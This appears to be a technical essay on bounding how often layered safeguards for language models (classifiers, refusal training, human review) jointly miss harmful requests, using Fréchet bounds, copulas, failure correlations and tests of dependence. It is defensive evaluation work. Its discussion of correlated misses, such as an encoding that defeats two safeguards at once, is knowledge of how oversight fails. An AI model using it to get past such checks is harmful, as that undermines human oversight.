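# Narrowing the Bounds on Joint Safeguard Failure with Partial Knowledge of Dependence

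## What do separate miss rates say about safeguards failing together?

Companies that offer large language models (AI systems that produce text) usually use several safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful inputs or outputs. Common safeguards include a classifier, which is a separate model that scores how harmful a request looks; refusal training, which teaches the main model to decline harmful requests; and review by a person. Engineers call this layering defence in depth, and it has a long history in fields such as nuclear safety. Harm then requires a joint failure, in which every safeguard misses the same harmful input.

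Testers mostly measure safeguards one at a time. Each test gives a miss rate, the share of harmful inputs in a stated population that the safeguard fails to stop. A deployer needs the joint failure rate, the share that all the safeguards miss, but separate miss rates only confine it to a range, usually a wide one. How much that range narrows depends on what else is known about how the failures are related.

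In the example used throughout, the classifier misses 5% of a fixed population of harmful requests, refusal training misses 10% and human review misses 20%. Harm occurs only when all three miss the same request.

### The population behind a miss rate

Each of those percentages applies only to that population. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. One safeguard, a set of 174 text-matching rules, missed 6.2% and 6.1% of the dangerous actions in two collections. It missed 52.9% in a third collection, which involved cloud accounts, databases and similar areas that the rules did not cover. Only the mix of inputs differed between the collections; no attacker was adapting to the rules.

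A calculation about joint failure therefore needs all its miss rates to refer to the same distribution of harmful inputs. If one safeguard's 5% comes from one benchmark and another's 10% comes from a different one, the arithmetic below doesn't bound their joint failure rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a less obvious version of this mistake. An experimenter lets an attacker craft a fresh prompt against each safeguard, records which harmful goals the attacker reaches, and compares the lists. But the prompt that gets past a filter for odd-looking text is not the prompt that fools a classifier, so the overlap between the lists shows only shared goals and doesn't limit how often both safeguards miss the same prompt.

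The running example uses two conventions. First, the reviewer's 20% miss rate covers all harmful requests in the population, including those that the classifier or the model would have stopped anyway. A rate measured only on requests that the other two safeguards missed would be a conditional rate, and multiplying it by their joint miss rate would give the exact rate at which all three fail, with no assumptions. Second, a request that the classifier escalates to the reviewer counts as a classifier miss. Otherwise, a request that the classifier escalates and the reviewer approves would do harm without being counted as a joint failure. This choice can change a miss rate substantially. One of the language-model judges that Yang tested had a miss rate of 1.4% when escalation counted as a catch and 9.8% when it did not.

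### Multiplying the rates

The usual calculation multiplies the miss rates: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or one request in a thousand. This is correct if the failures are independent, meaning that knowing which safeguards missed a request doesn't change the chance that another misses it too. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply illustrative miss rates of 40%, 30% and 50% for a model's refusals, an input classifier and an output filter, and get 6%. They also warn that the product rule fails when, for instance, the layers come from the same model family.

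Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If each technique fails exactly when the others do, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a billion, even though the individual failure rates are the same.

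Real safeguards can land in quite different places. In Yang's data, which contain 560 actions that ought to be blocked, one language-model judge missed 10.5%. Paired with the rules, which missed 13.4% overall, it should by multiplication have let 1.4% through; the observed figure was 1.3%, or 7 actions. Paired with a second judge that also missed 10.5%, it should have let 1.1% through. The observed figure was 5.2%, or 29 actions. So the partner with the worse miss rate made the better pair by a factor of four, and nobody could have read that off the separate rates. (These figures count escalation as a catch.)

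Independence is best treated as a reference value, a marked point somewhere inside the range. The range itself needs no assumption about dependence.

### The Fréchet bounds

Suppose two safeguards have miss rates p and q, and the probability that both miss is an unknown x. Every harmful input is missed by both safeguards, by only the first, by only the second, or by neither.

| | Second safeguard misses | Second safeguard stops | Total |
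|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard misses | x | p − x | p |
| First safeguard stops | q − x | 1 − p − q + x | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

Once p and q are known, x fills in everything else. No cell can be negative, and that gives four conditions: x is at least 0, at most p, at most q, and at least p + q − 1. Together:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(p, q)

These are the Fréchet bounds. Every x between them gives a valid table, so they cannot be tightened using p and q alone. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, credit George Boole (1854) with the bounds on the joint probability of two events and Maurice Fréchet (1935) with the proof that they are the best possible.

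For the classifier and refusal training, p + q − 1 is negative, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is the smaller miss rate, 5%. Independence would put the joint failure probability at 0.5%. It helps to see the extremes as counts out of 1,000 harmful requests. With total overlap, everything the classifier misses also gets past refusal training:

| Total overlap | Refusal training misses | Refusal training stops | Total |
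|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Classifier stops | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

With no overlap, refusal training catches every one of the classifier's 50 misses:

| No overlap | Refusal training misses | Refusal training stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Classifier stops | 100 | 850 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

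The totals along the edges are identical. Someone who tested the two safeguards separately would report 5% and 10% in both worlds.

With a third miss rate r, the bounds become:

max(0, p + q + r − 2) ≤ x ≤ min(p, q, r)

The upper bound is the best safeguard's miss rate, because every input that gets past all three safeguards gets past that one. The lower bound comes from the sum of the catch rates, (1 − p) + (1 − q) + (1 − r). The safeguards together stop at most this share of inputs, even if no two of them ever stop the same input, so at least the remainder gets through. The lower bound is therefore above zero only when the catch rates add up to less than 100%. In the running example the catch rates are 95%, 90% and 80%, which add up to 265%, so the lower bound is 0.

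| Safeguards | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and refusal training | 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Classifier and human review | 0 | 1% | 5% |
| Refusal training and human review | 0 | 2% | 10% |
| All three | 0 | 0.1% | 5% |

In the last row, adding refusal training and human review to the classifier cuts the independent value from 5% to 0.1%. The worst case stays at 5%, the same as for the classifier alone, which is 50 times the new independent value.

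Ferson and colleagues argue that when the dependence is unknown, the default should be to assume nothing about it, rather than to assume independence. Their example is the risk that a pressure tank ruptures. The standard analysis, which assumes that all components fail independently, gives about 0.000035 per use. Dropping all assumptions about dependence gives a range from 0.00003 to 0.00014, so the worst case is only about four times the standard figure. But nearly all of the standard figure comes from two components, the tank and one relay, either of which can cause a rupture by failing alone. Almost all of the increase in the worst case comes from the remaining routes, in which a pressure switch must fail together with another part. Dependence matters most when several things must fail together, as they must in any joint safeguard failure.

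### Failure events and the scores behind them

So far we have treated a safeguard as either missing a request or stopping it, but that result usually depends on something graded. A classifier typically produces a number, and an operator picks the cut-off for blocking. In the seven-part stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed built, four safeguards worked this way, each with its cut-off set to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. A separate guard model returned only a verdict.

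A model's tendency to refuse a prompt is a matter of degree. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the wording). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the outcome changed between refusing, partly complying and complying. Each prompt therefore has a refusal rate, and some prompts are much closer than others to the point where the outcome changes. The rate doesn't determine the outcome of a single attempt, so a score that does must also include the random variation between attempts. A human reviewer presumably has degrees of suspicion as well.

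For convenience, we orient all scores so that a low score means little sign of harm and hence a miss. If we rank the harmful requests from lowest to highest classifier score, the classifier misses the first 5%. The refusal training and human review scores each give their own ranking, and those safeguards miss the first 10% and 20% of theirs, respectively. Each safeguard therefore misses a request when its score is in the lowest share p, where p is that safeguard's miss rate, so the original units of the scores no longer matter.

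### The copula

Let U be a request's position in the classifier's line, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let V be its position in the line for refusal training. Leaving ties aside, U and V are each spread evenly over that interval, whatever the safeguards are like. All the information about dependence lies in how the two positions go together. The copula is the function that records this:

C(u, v) = the probability that U ≤ u and V ≤ v

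When u and v are the miss rates p and q, C(u, v) is the joint failure probability. In the example, this is C(0.05, 0.10), or C(0.05, 0.10, 0.20) with human review included. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) treats the logical "and" the same way, as a function that takes two event probabilities and returns the probability that both occur.

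Sklar's theorem (1959) guarantees that such a function exists for any pair of quantities. Under perfect dependence, the two lines have the same order and the copula is C(u, v) = min(u, v). Under independence, it is C(u, v) = uv. Under opposite dependence, one line is the reverse of the other and C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0). At (0.05, 0.10), these three copulas give 5%, 0.5% and 0, which match the upper Fréchet bound, the independent value and the lower Fréchet bound. Every other copula for two quantities lies between the first and the third.

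Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, objects to using a whole function when the answer is a single number. For two yes-or-no events, only one point of the copula affects the data, and countless copulas of very different shapes pass through that point. A record of which requests each safeguard missed can therefore never reveal the copula of the scores. The objection is right about events, but the copula is still useful because some of what people know, or think they know, is about the scores, for example that two classifiers rank requests in much the same order. Such knowledge restricts the whole function, and the question is how tightly it bounds the value at the one relevant point, which is deep in the corner where both scores are low. If an operator moves a cut-off, the point moves too, and a joint failure rate measured at the old cut-offs no longer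 applies.

### Four kinds of partial knowledge

An analyst who does not know C(p, q) may still have one of four kinds of partial knowledge about the dependence. The first is its sign, for example that two safeguards miss the same requests at least as often as independence implies. For scores, the same property at every pair of cut-offs is called positive quadrant dependence. The second is the failure correlation, or phi, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no failure indicators. The third is a rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two scores rank the requests. The fourth is an assumed copula family, which is a formula for C with one or two parameters left to estimate.

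Any of these may lower the upper end of the range, raise the lower end, or do neither. Which end moves matters more than how narrow the range becomes. Suppose a deployer has to show that fewer than 1% of harmful requests get past all three safeguards, and the miss rates alone allow anything up to 5%. An assumption that raises the lower end from 0 to 0.1% narrows the range but doesn't help the deployer, who needs the upper end to fall below 1%.

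## What does knowing the sign of the dependence add?

An analyst may have no figure for how strongly two safeguards' failures go together and still be confident of the direction. If one company trains two classifiers on the same data, for example, they presumably share misses at least as often as chance would produce. Lehmann (1966), in *Some Concepts of Dependence*, gave three successively stronger definitions of positive dependence. The weakest, positive quadrant dependence, bears directly on joint failure. Two scores have this property if, at every pair of cut-offs, the chance that both scores fall below their cut-offs is at least the product of the separate chances. In terms of the copula:

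C(u, v) ≥ uv for every u and v between 0 and 1

Negative quadrant dependence is the same condition with ≤ in place of ≥. Independent scores satisfy both conditions. Many pairs of scores satisfy neither, because their joint chance is above the product at some cut-offs and below it at others.

For two failure events there is only one joint probability x to compare with the product pq, so every pair of events has a sign. Adding the sign to the Fréchet bounds gives:

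- positive dependence: pq ≤ x ≤ min(p, q)
- negative dependence: max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ x ≤ pq

Ferson and colleagues credit Williamson (1989) with suggesting that analysts can use the sign of the dependence even when they know little else about it. The ranges for the classifier and refusal training are as follows.

| What the analyst knows | Lowest joint failure rate | Highest joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
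| Miss rates only | 0 | 5% |
| Miss rates and a positive sign | 0.5% | 5% |
| Miss rates and a negative sign | 0 | 0.5% |

Knowing that the dependence is positive raises the lower bound on the joint failure rate but leaves the upper bound unchanged, because the worst case, total overlap, is itself a form of positive dependence. This knowledge therefore doesn't help a deployer who has to show that the joint failure rate is below 1%.

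Knowing the sign does change the meaning of the product of the miss rates. Without the sign, 0.5% is a point inside the range, but if the dependence is positive, it is the best case. Someone who multiplies the miss rates while conceding that the failures are probably positively related is reporting the most favourable figure their own beliefs allow.

Only non-positive dependence makes the product a safe upper bound, and good grounds for assuming it are harder to find. Ferson and colleagues suggest that components with a common vendor or repair history will tend to fail together. They also give an example of the opposite, in which one of two redundant safety systems always activates first for a certain kind of event. It ages faster than its partner, so the two may be less likely to fail at the same time. Software doesn't wear out like this, and the nearest equivalent is probably specialisation.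 Suppose half of the harmful requests are in a language in which the classifier misses nothing, and the other half are in a language in which refusal training misses nothing. No request then gets past both. *Two Concepts of Positive Dependence* (Ahmed, Langberg and colleagues, 1978) gives an example with this structure, in which two quantities are independent under each of two conditions but negatively related overall.

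### When one failure is enough

The effect of the sign reverses where a single failure causes harm. Suppose an AI agent's task calls for two separate checks, one to stop it from deleting files and another to stop it from sending out private data. Harm follows if either check fails. The probability of at least one failure is p + q − x, so more overlap means less harm. Positive dependence now removes the pessimistic end of the range:

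max(p, q) ≤ probability of at least one failure ≤ p + q − pq

With failure rates of 5% and 10%, knowing that the dependence is positive lowers the highest possible chance of at least one failure from 15% to 14.5%. The reduction is exactly pq, the product of the two rates, which is small when both failures are rare.

Knowing the sign of the dependence narrows the bounds more when the events are more likely. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) introduces Praline, a tool that bounds the probabilities of conclusions in a logic program. Praline first works out the sign of the dependence between pairs of facts. In one of the paper's examples, two points in a network are connected if either of two routes is open, and the routes have probabilities of 0.252 and 0.288 of being open. Without the sign, the probability of a connection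 could be as high as 0.54. Knowing that the dependence is positive lowers that limit to about 0.47.

Praline deduces the sign from the user's other inputs. In the example, three links in the network each exist with probability 0.6. When the third link exists, the first exists 80% of the time and the second 83%. The first two must therefore both exist in at least 63% of those cases, which is 37.8% of all cases. Independence would give 36%, so the dependence is positive. In the same way, measuring how two safeguards each overlap with a third could settle the sign of their dependence without testing the two together.

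### Three safeguards

With three safeguards, checking the sign of the dependence for each pair isn't enough. In an artificial counterexample, each safeguard misses half of the requests, and the number of safeguards that miss any given request is always even.

| Share of requests | Classifier | Refusal training | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | stops | stops | stops |
| 25% | misses | misses | stops |
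| 25% | misses | stops | misses |
| 25% | stops | misses | misses |

Any two of the safeguards both miss 25% of requests, which is the product of 50% and 50%, so every pair is independent. Yet no request gets past all three, although the product of their miss rates is 12.5%. Ahmed and colleagues use this construction to show that positive dependence in every pair doesn't carry over to the whole set. They also swap "misses" and "stops" throughout the table, which keeps the pairs independent but lets 25% of requests get past all three safeguards, twice the product.

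The opposite case is more worrying for a deployer. In the running example, suppose all three pairs of safeguards are known to be independent. The three safeguards can't miss more requests together than the classifier and refusal training do, so the joint failure rate is at most 0.5%. It can reach that limit, which is five times the 0.1% found by multiplying the three miss rates. Out of 1,000 requests, the classifier and refusal training would both miss 5, and the reviewer would miss the same 5. The reviewer's other 195 misses could still be spread so that every pair is independent.

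That is still a large improvement on 5%, and it doesn't require non-positive signs for all three pairs. Knowing that the dependence between the classifier and refusal training is non-positive is enough to lower the worst case for the whole stack to 0.5%. Knowing that all three pairs are positively dependent doesn't change either bound, so the joint failure rate can still be anything from 0 to 5%.

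The sign of dependence for a whole set of scores needs its own definition. Scores have positive orthant dependence if, for any cut-offs, the chance that they all fall below their cut-offs is at least the product of their separate chances of doing so. A parallel condition covers all the scores falling above their cut-offs. With two scores the conditions are equivalent, but with three, one can hold without the other. In the table above, all three safeguards stop 25% of requests, more than the 12.5% that independence gives, but they jointly miss less than 12.5%. A low score means a miss here, so the "below" condition is the one that matters for joint failure. If it holds, the running example's joint failure rate is at least 0.1%.

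*Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1967) defines a stronger condition called association. The scores are associated if the covariance is zero or more for every pair of summaries that never go down when a score goes up, such as the lowest score and the number of safeguards that stop the request. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

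Association implies both orthant conditions. It also applies to groups of safeguards, so the chance that all three miss is at least the chance that two of them both miss times the chance that the third misses. Suppose a test showed that 2% of requests get past both the classifier and refusal training. Given the third safeguard's 20% miss rate, association would then raise the lower bound on the chance that all three miss from 0.1% to 2% × 20% = 0.4%.

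An argument about how the scores arise can establish association, even though association covers so many summaries that it sounds harder to justify than orthant dependence. Independent quantities are associated, and Esary and colleagues showed that non-decreasing functions of associated quantities are associated too. Suppose each safeguard's score rises with some shared feature of the request, such as how openly it states a harmful purpose, and otherwise depends only on its own independent chance influences. Then the scores are associated, and so are the verdicts at any cut-offs. The argument fails if the shared feature raises one score and lowers another.

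None of these positive dependence conditions lowers the upper bound, because in the worst case all three scores rank the requests in the same order, and scores that do so are associated.

### Negative dependence among three or more

Although two rankings can be exact opposites, three cannot all be opposites of each other. If the refusal training ranking reverses the classifier's, and the human review ranking reverses the refusal training ranking, then human review and the classifier rank requests identically. As a result, any set of miss rates has a single most positively dependent arrangement, but for three or more safeguards there is in general no single most negatively dependent one, as *Negative Dependence in Bernoulli Distributions* (Mutti, 2026) describes.

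Suppose three safeguards each miss 50 out of 100 requests. The classifier could miss the first 50 and refusal training the last 50, so that they never miss the same one. Each of the reviewer's 50 misses is then a request that one of the other two also misses. Moving the reviewer's misses away from the classifier's moves them onto refusal training's, so which arrangement counts as extreme depends on which overlap matters most.

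There is an exception when failures are rare enough that the miss rates add up to no more than 100%. It is then possible for no request to get past more than one safeguard, and that arrangement is a single extreme. In the running example, the miss rates add up to only 35%.

The deployer, though, cares about the upper end, and needs a condition that keeps the joint failure rate at or below the product. One such condition is negative association, which requires non-decreasing summaries of separate groups of safeguards to have a covariance of zero or less. For example, the classifier's score and the lower of the other two scores must meet this requirement. The groups have to be separate because any quantity that varies has a positive covariance with itself. Under negative association, the highest possible joint failure rate in the running example is 0.1%.

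| What the analyst knows about the three safeguards | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates only | 0 | 5% |
| Every pair positively dependent | 0 | 5% |
| Positive orthant dependence, or association | 0.1% | 5% |
| Every pair independent, or negatively dependent | 0 | 0.5% |
| Negative association | 0 | 0.1% |

### A positive correlation between scores

People are more likely to know the correlation between two scores than whether the joint chance is at least the product of the separate chances at every pair of cut-offs. By Hoeffding's identity, the covariance of two scores is the gap between the joint chance and that product, C(u, v) − uv, added up over all pairs of cut-offs on the original scales. Positive quadrant dependence means the gap is never negative, so it implies a correlation of zero or more. The reverse doesn't follow, because a positive total may include negative gaps.

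*A Framework for Positive Dependence* (Kimeldorf and Sampson, 1989) gives a small example in which two quantities have a slightly positive covariance that turns negative once a threshold converts one of them into a yes-or-no variable. The example is more instructive for safeguards when the scale of the first quantity is reversed.

| Share of requests | First safeguard's score | Second safeguard's score |
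|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.5 |

The correlation between these scores is about −0.05, but the joint failure rate can still exceed the product of the miss rates. Suppose each safeguard misses only the requests that it scores at 0. Both then miss the same 10% of requests, so the joint failure rate is 10%, ten times the product. An analyst who took the negative correlation as a sign of negative dependence would wrongly treat the product as a safe upper bound. The correlation is negative because the scores disagree about the requests that both safeguards stop, and this outweighs their complete agreement about the requests that both miss. Only the latter requests affect joint failure. Rank correlations also average over all cut-offs, although they do restrict the joint failure rate somewhat.

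### Testing the sign

Positive quadrant dependence has to hold at every pair of cut-offs, so a test has to examine the whole copula. Gijbels, Omelka and Sznajder (2010), in *Positive quadrant dependence tests for copulas*, take positive quadrant dependence as the null hypothesis, the one that stands unless the data contradict it. They estimate the copula from paired observations and measure how far it drops below uv. One measure is the largest shortfall, another is the average squared shortfall, and a third is the same average with extra weight near the borders, where they note that important differences between copulas often occur. They reject the hypothesis if the shortfall is larger than it would be in 95% of samples of independent data.

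They tried the tests on simulated samples of 200 observations. When the dependence was negative everywhere, with a Kendall's tau of −0.11 and a largest shortfall of about 0.029 in the true copula, the simplest version of the largest-shortfall test detected it in 53% to 61% of samples. When a shortfall of the same maximum size covered only half of the cut-off pairs, that version detected it in 38% of samples and the border-weighted version in 62%. For a copula whose largest shortfall was 0.004, the largest-shortfall test rejected in 0.1% of samples.

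Those figures are discouraging for safeguards. At the running example's cut-offs, uv is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. A copula can't go below zero, so the largest possible shortfall there is 0.005, which occurs when the two safeguards never miss the same request. Under independence, 200 requests would produce one joint miss on average, and 37% of samples that size would have none. Rejecting independence at the 5% level would take about 600 requests with no joint misses, or about 3,000 for all three safeguards. The simulations also looked for the largest shortfall on a grid with steps of 0.05, which would have no interior points in the region where a classifier with a 1% miss rate fails.

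Extra weight on the corner helps only if the corner contains observations. However, *Non-Parametric Weighted Tests for Independence Based on Empirical Copula Process* (2013) reports that the choice of weights changed detection rates by up to a factor of four, with the largest effects where extreme values tend to occur together.

A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence of a positive sign. Gijbels and colleagues also applied their tests to 259 paired observations of a Belgian stock index and the euro–dollar exchange rate. Kendall's tau was −0.06, which if anything suggests negative dependence, yet all but one of the tests failed to reject positive quadrant dependence.

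Other tests place the burden of proof differently. *Testing for Positive Quadrant Dependence* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests independence against strictly positive dependence. This is reasonable if those are the only two possibilities, but it doesn't check whether the sign changes somewhere. *Nonparametric tests for positive quadrant dependence* (Denuit and Scaillet, 2002) offers a distance test and an intersection-union test, and extends them to orthant dependence. The intersection-union test accepts positive dependence only if the data support the inequality at every point examined. This standard is more demanding, and the data are least likely to meet it in the corner, where there are only a handful of observations.

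The deployer's problem is worse still, because the sign that would help is the negative one. If a test takes non-positive dependence as its null hypothesis, a small sample will often fail to reject that assumption even when it is false. Suppose that the classifier and refusal training both miss 1.5% of requests, three times the product of their individual miss rates. In a sample of 200 requests, rejecting a joint miss rate of 0.5% at the 5% level would take at least four joint misses, and about two samples in three would contain fewer. In Yang's data, the two language-model judges share enough misses to make the sign of their dependence plainly positive. The rules and one of the judges shared about one miss fewer than independence predicts, which doesn't establish a negative sign.

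If enough requests have been run through all the safeguards, an analyst can count the joint misses at the cut-offs in use. The analyst can then estimate the size of the dependence as well as its sign, without making any claim about other cut-offs.

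## What does a known correlation between failures add?

For two safeguards with known miss rates, the failure correlation, phi, gives the exact joint failure rate, x, instead of a range. If only an upper limit on phi is known, the worst case is still lower, which isn't true if phi is only known to be positive.

### From phi to the joint failure rate

Let A equal 1 when the classifier misses a request and 0 when it stops it, and let B do the same for refusal training. The averages of A and B are the miss rates p and q. The product AB equals 1 only when both safeguards miss, so its average is x, and the covariance of A and B is x − pq. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the variance of A is p − p², or p(1 − p), and the variance of B is q(1 − q). A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which gives:

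phi = (x − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

x = pq + phi × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues take the second formula from a 1995 paper by Douglas Lucas on borrowers who default together. Much of the work on phi comes from credit risk, where lenders worry about joint defaults for the same reason deployers worry about joint misses.

For the classifier and refusal training, pq is 0.5% and the square root is 0.0654, so each 0.1 of phi adds about 0.65 percentage points to the joint failure rate. The joint rate is 1.2% when phi is 0.1 and 2.5% when phi is 0.3. If the deployer needs a joint rate below 1%, phi has to be below about 0.08.

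Phi can't take every value between −1 and 1. Putting the Fréchet bounds into the first formula gives the attainable range for each pair in the running example.

| Pair | Lowest phi | Highest phi |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and refusal training | −0.08 | 0.69 |
| Classifier and human review | −0.11 | 0.46 |
| Refusal training and human review | −0.17 | 0.67 |

When p is the smaller miss rate and q the larger, the highest possible phi is √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))), which equals 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. The same phi can therefore indicate different amounts of overlap for different pairs. A phi of 0.45 between the classifier and the reviewer means a joint failure rate of 4.9% out of a possible 5%, so the reviewer misses nearly everything the classifier misses. The same phi between the classifier and refusal training means a joint failure rate of 3.4%. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against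 comparing phi across pairs for this reason, and Yang reports each phi alongside its share of the maximum.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that the formula assumes both safeguards judge the same input. Many deployed stacks run safeguards in sequence, and some safeguards alter the prompt before passing it on, for example by adding an instruction at the front. The second safeguard's miss rate then has to be measured on the altered prompts.

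### When both miss rates are small

If two safeguards have the same miss rate p, the formula becomes x = p² + phi × p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives p + phi × (1 − p), the chance that the second safeguard misses a request that the first has missed. As p shrinks, this chance approaches phi rather than zero.

Suppose each safeguard misses 1% of requests and phi is 0.3. The second safeguard then misses 31% of the requests that the first misses, so the joint failure rate is 0.31%. Multiplying the miss rates would give 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 31. With the same phi and the running example's miss rates, the product is too low by a factor of only five.

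*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, reaches a similar conclusion by separating out a common cause. Let c be the probability that a shared cause defeats both safeguards, and let a and b be their independent failure probabilities when it is absent. Both safeguards fail with probability c + (1 − c)ab. Suppose 0.3% of harmful requests use an encoding that neither safeguard can read, and each safeguard independently misses 0.7% of the rest. Each safeguard then misses about 1% of all harmful requests, and about 0.305% get past both. The encoding accounts for 98% of the joint failures but less than a third of each safeguard's misses, so someone testing one safeguard at a time could easily treat it as a minor problem.

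### The correlated AND gate

Analysts rarely know phi or the miss rates exactly. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues handle this with a correlated AND gate, which extends their "and" function to accept a correlation as well as the two probabilities. The gate uses the formula above whenever the correlation is attainable. If the correlation is too high for the given probabilities, the gate returns the upper Fréchet bound, and if it is too low, the lower bound. For probabilities of 30% and 20% and a correlation of −1, the formula alone gives an impossible −12%. The lowest attainable correlation is about −0.33, so the gate returns the lower bound, 0.

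The gate's output never falls when either probability or the correlation rises. To find the range of outputs for a range of inputs, it is therefore enough to calculate twice, once with every input at its lower end and once with every input at its upper end. In the paper's example, the first probability is between 0.2 and 0.3, the second is between 0.45 and 0.5, and the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.4:

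- lowest: 0.2 × 0.45 − 0.2 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.55) = 0.0502
- highest: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2417

In the running example, suppose the classifier misses between 4% and 6% of requests, refusal training misses between 8% and 12%, and phi is between 0.1 and 0.3. The joint failure rate is then between 0.85% and 3.0%. The lower limit on phi affects only the 0.85% figure, so a deployer trying to show that the stack is safe needs evidence for the upper limit on phi. If phi could be anything from −1 to 1, the gate returns the Fréchet bounds.

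Miralles-Dolz and colleagues applied the gate to the pressure tank example that Ferson and colleagues had used, this time giving each component's failure probability as an interval. With no assumptions about dependence, the probability of a rupture could be as high as 0.00019. They then added what an engineer might know about each connection: independence at one, a correlation of 0.15 at another, a range of −0.2 to 0.2 at a third, perfect dependence at a fourth and nothing at a fifth. The upper limit fell to 0.000066, about a third of what it had been, while full independence would have given 0.000041. Rough information about dependence therefore removed most of the gap between the original limit and the figure for full independence, provided that the information was right.

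### Two levels of dependence

Phi describes whether two safeguards miss the same requests, which Miralles-Dolz and colleagues call lower-level dependence. They use a separate term, upper-level dependence, for whether an analyst's errors about the two miss rates are related. Ferson and Sentz (2017), in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, note that events can be independent even when the data behind their estimated probabilities are not, and that each combination of assumptions at the two levels gives a different answer.

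Suppose two classifiers fail independently, so phi is 0, but their true miss rates are uncertain. Each rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%.

| How the two uncertain miss rates are related | Average joint failure rate | Chance that it is 0.64% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.25% | 25% |
| Always equal | 0.34% | 50% |
| Always opposite | 0.16% | 0 |

The rows differ in the probability that both classifiers are worse than average, not in which requests they miss.

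Nuclear engineers call the case in the second row a "state of knowledge correlation". It arises when identical or similar components get their estimated failure rates from the same data (Choi, 2017, *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*). Safeguards can have the same problem. If a tester measures two safeguards on one benchmark with too few hard requests, both estimated miss rates will be too low.

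Using the upper end of every interval avoids the issue because it already assumes that both rates are as bad as they can be. The upper level matters once the analyst attaches probabilities to the rates and reports an average or a level of confidence. For the pressure tank, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues asked how likely the rupture probability was to be at most 0.0001. They treated the uncertainties about the rates as independent throughout, which they say strongly affects the results. The answer was at least 97% when they assumed the events were independent too, and anywhere from 0 to 100% when they assumed nothing about the events' dependence.

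### Estimating phi requires counting joint failures

The formula for phi contains x, the joint failure rate, so calculating phi from data requires estimating x first. If the data come from the right population of requests, the deployer already has the answer from that estimate.

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 harmful requests through both safeguards. The classifier misses 100, refusal training misses 200, and both miss 24. The joint failure rate is 24 out of 2,000, or 1.2%, and phi is (0.012 − 0.005) / 0.0654, or about 0.11. Putting 0.11 back into the formula returns 1.2%, because phi was calculated from that rate.

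Yang also calculates a margin of error from the count, using the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval. Its lower limit is the joint failure rate at which 24 or more joint misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 24 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 24 joint misses in 2,000 requests, the interval is about 0.8% to 1.8%. The upper limit is far below the 5% that the miss rates alone allow. The calculation requires no assumption about the form of the dependence, but it does assume that the 2,000 requests are independent draws from the population, and twenty rewordings of one prompt would provide much less information than twenty separate requests.

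Engineers who study backup systems came to the same view. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) considered a safety system with two separately written programs, either of which can shut down a plant. They report that research had found no simple way to set an upper bound on the correlation between the programs' failures, and conclude that an assessor has to evaluate the pair as a whole.

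They also asked whether it helps to know how often each program failed by itself. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution (a statement of how plausible each possible rate is before testing) and updates it with the results. With the Dirichlet distribution, the most convenient prior for a two-by-two table, the conclusion about the joint rate depends only on the number of tests and the number of joint failures, so the separate failures add no information.

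With other priors, the separate failures slightly affect the estimate of the joint rate. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues took the two programs' failure rates as known, at 0.001 and 0.0005, and treated every joint rate up to 0.0005 as equally plausible. After 10,000 tests without a joint failure, they could be 95% sure that the joint rate was below 0.00029. If the tests also included the expected 10 and 5 separate failures, that limit fell to 0.00018. If neither program had failed at all, the limit rose to 0.00049, because a test run with no failures is more likely when the two programs' failures overlap and fewer inputs cause a failure.

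### When there are no joint misses

A test may also end with no joint misses. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule to surgeons who have seen no cases of a complication in n operations, which is to take about 3/n as the upper 95% limit on its probability. By the same rule, a test with no joint misses in 2,000 requests puts the upper limit on the probability of a joint miss at about 0.15%.

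Phi is misleading when no joint misses are observed, because its estimate is then the lowest attainable value and the formula gives a joint failure rate of exactly zero. Yang instead treats a count of zero as a one-sided limit.

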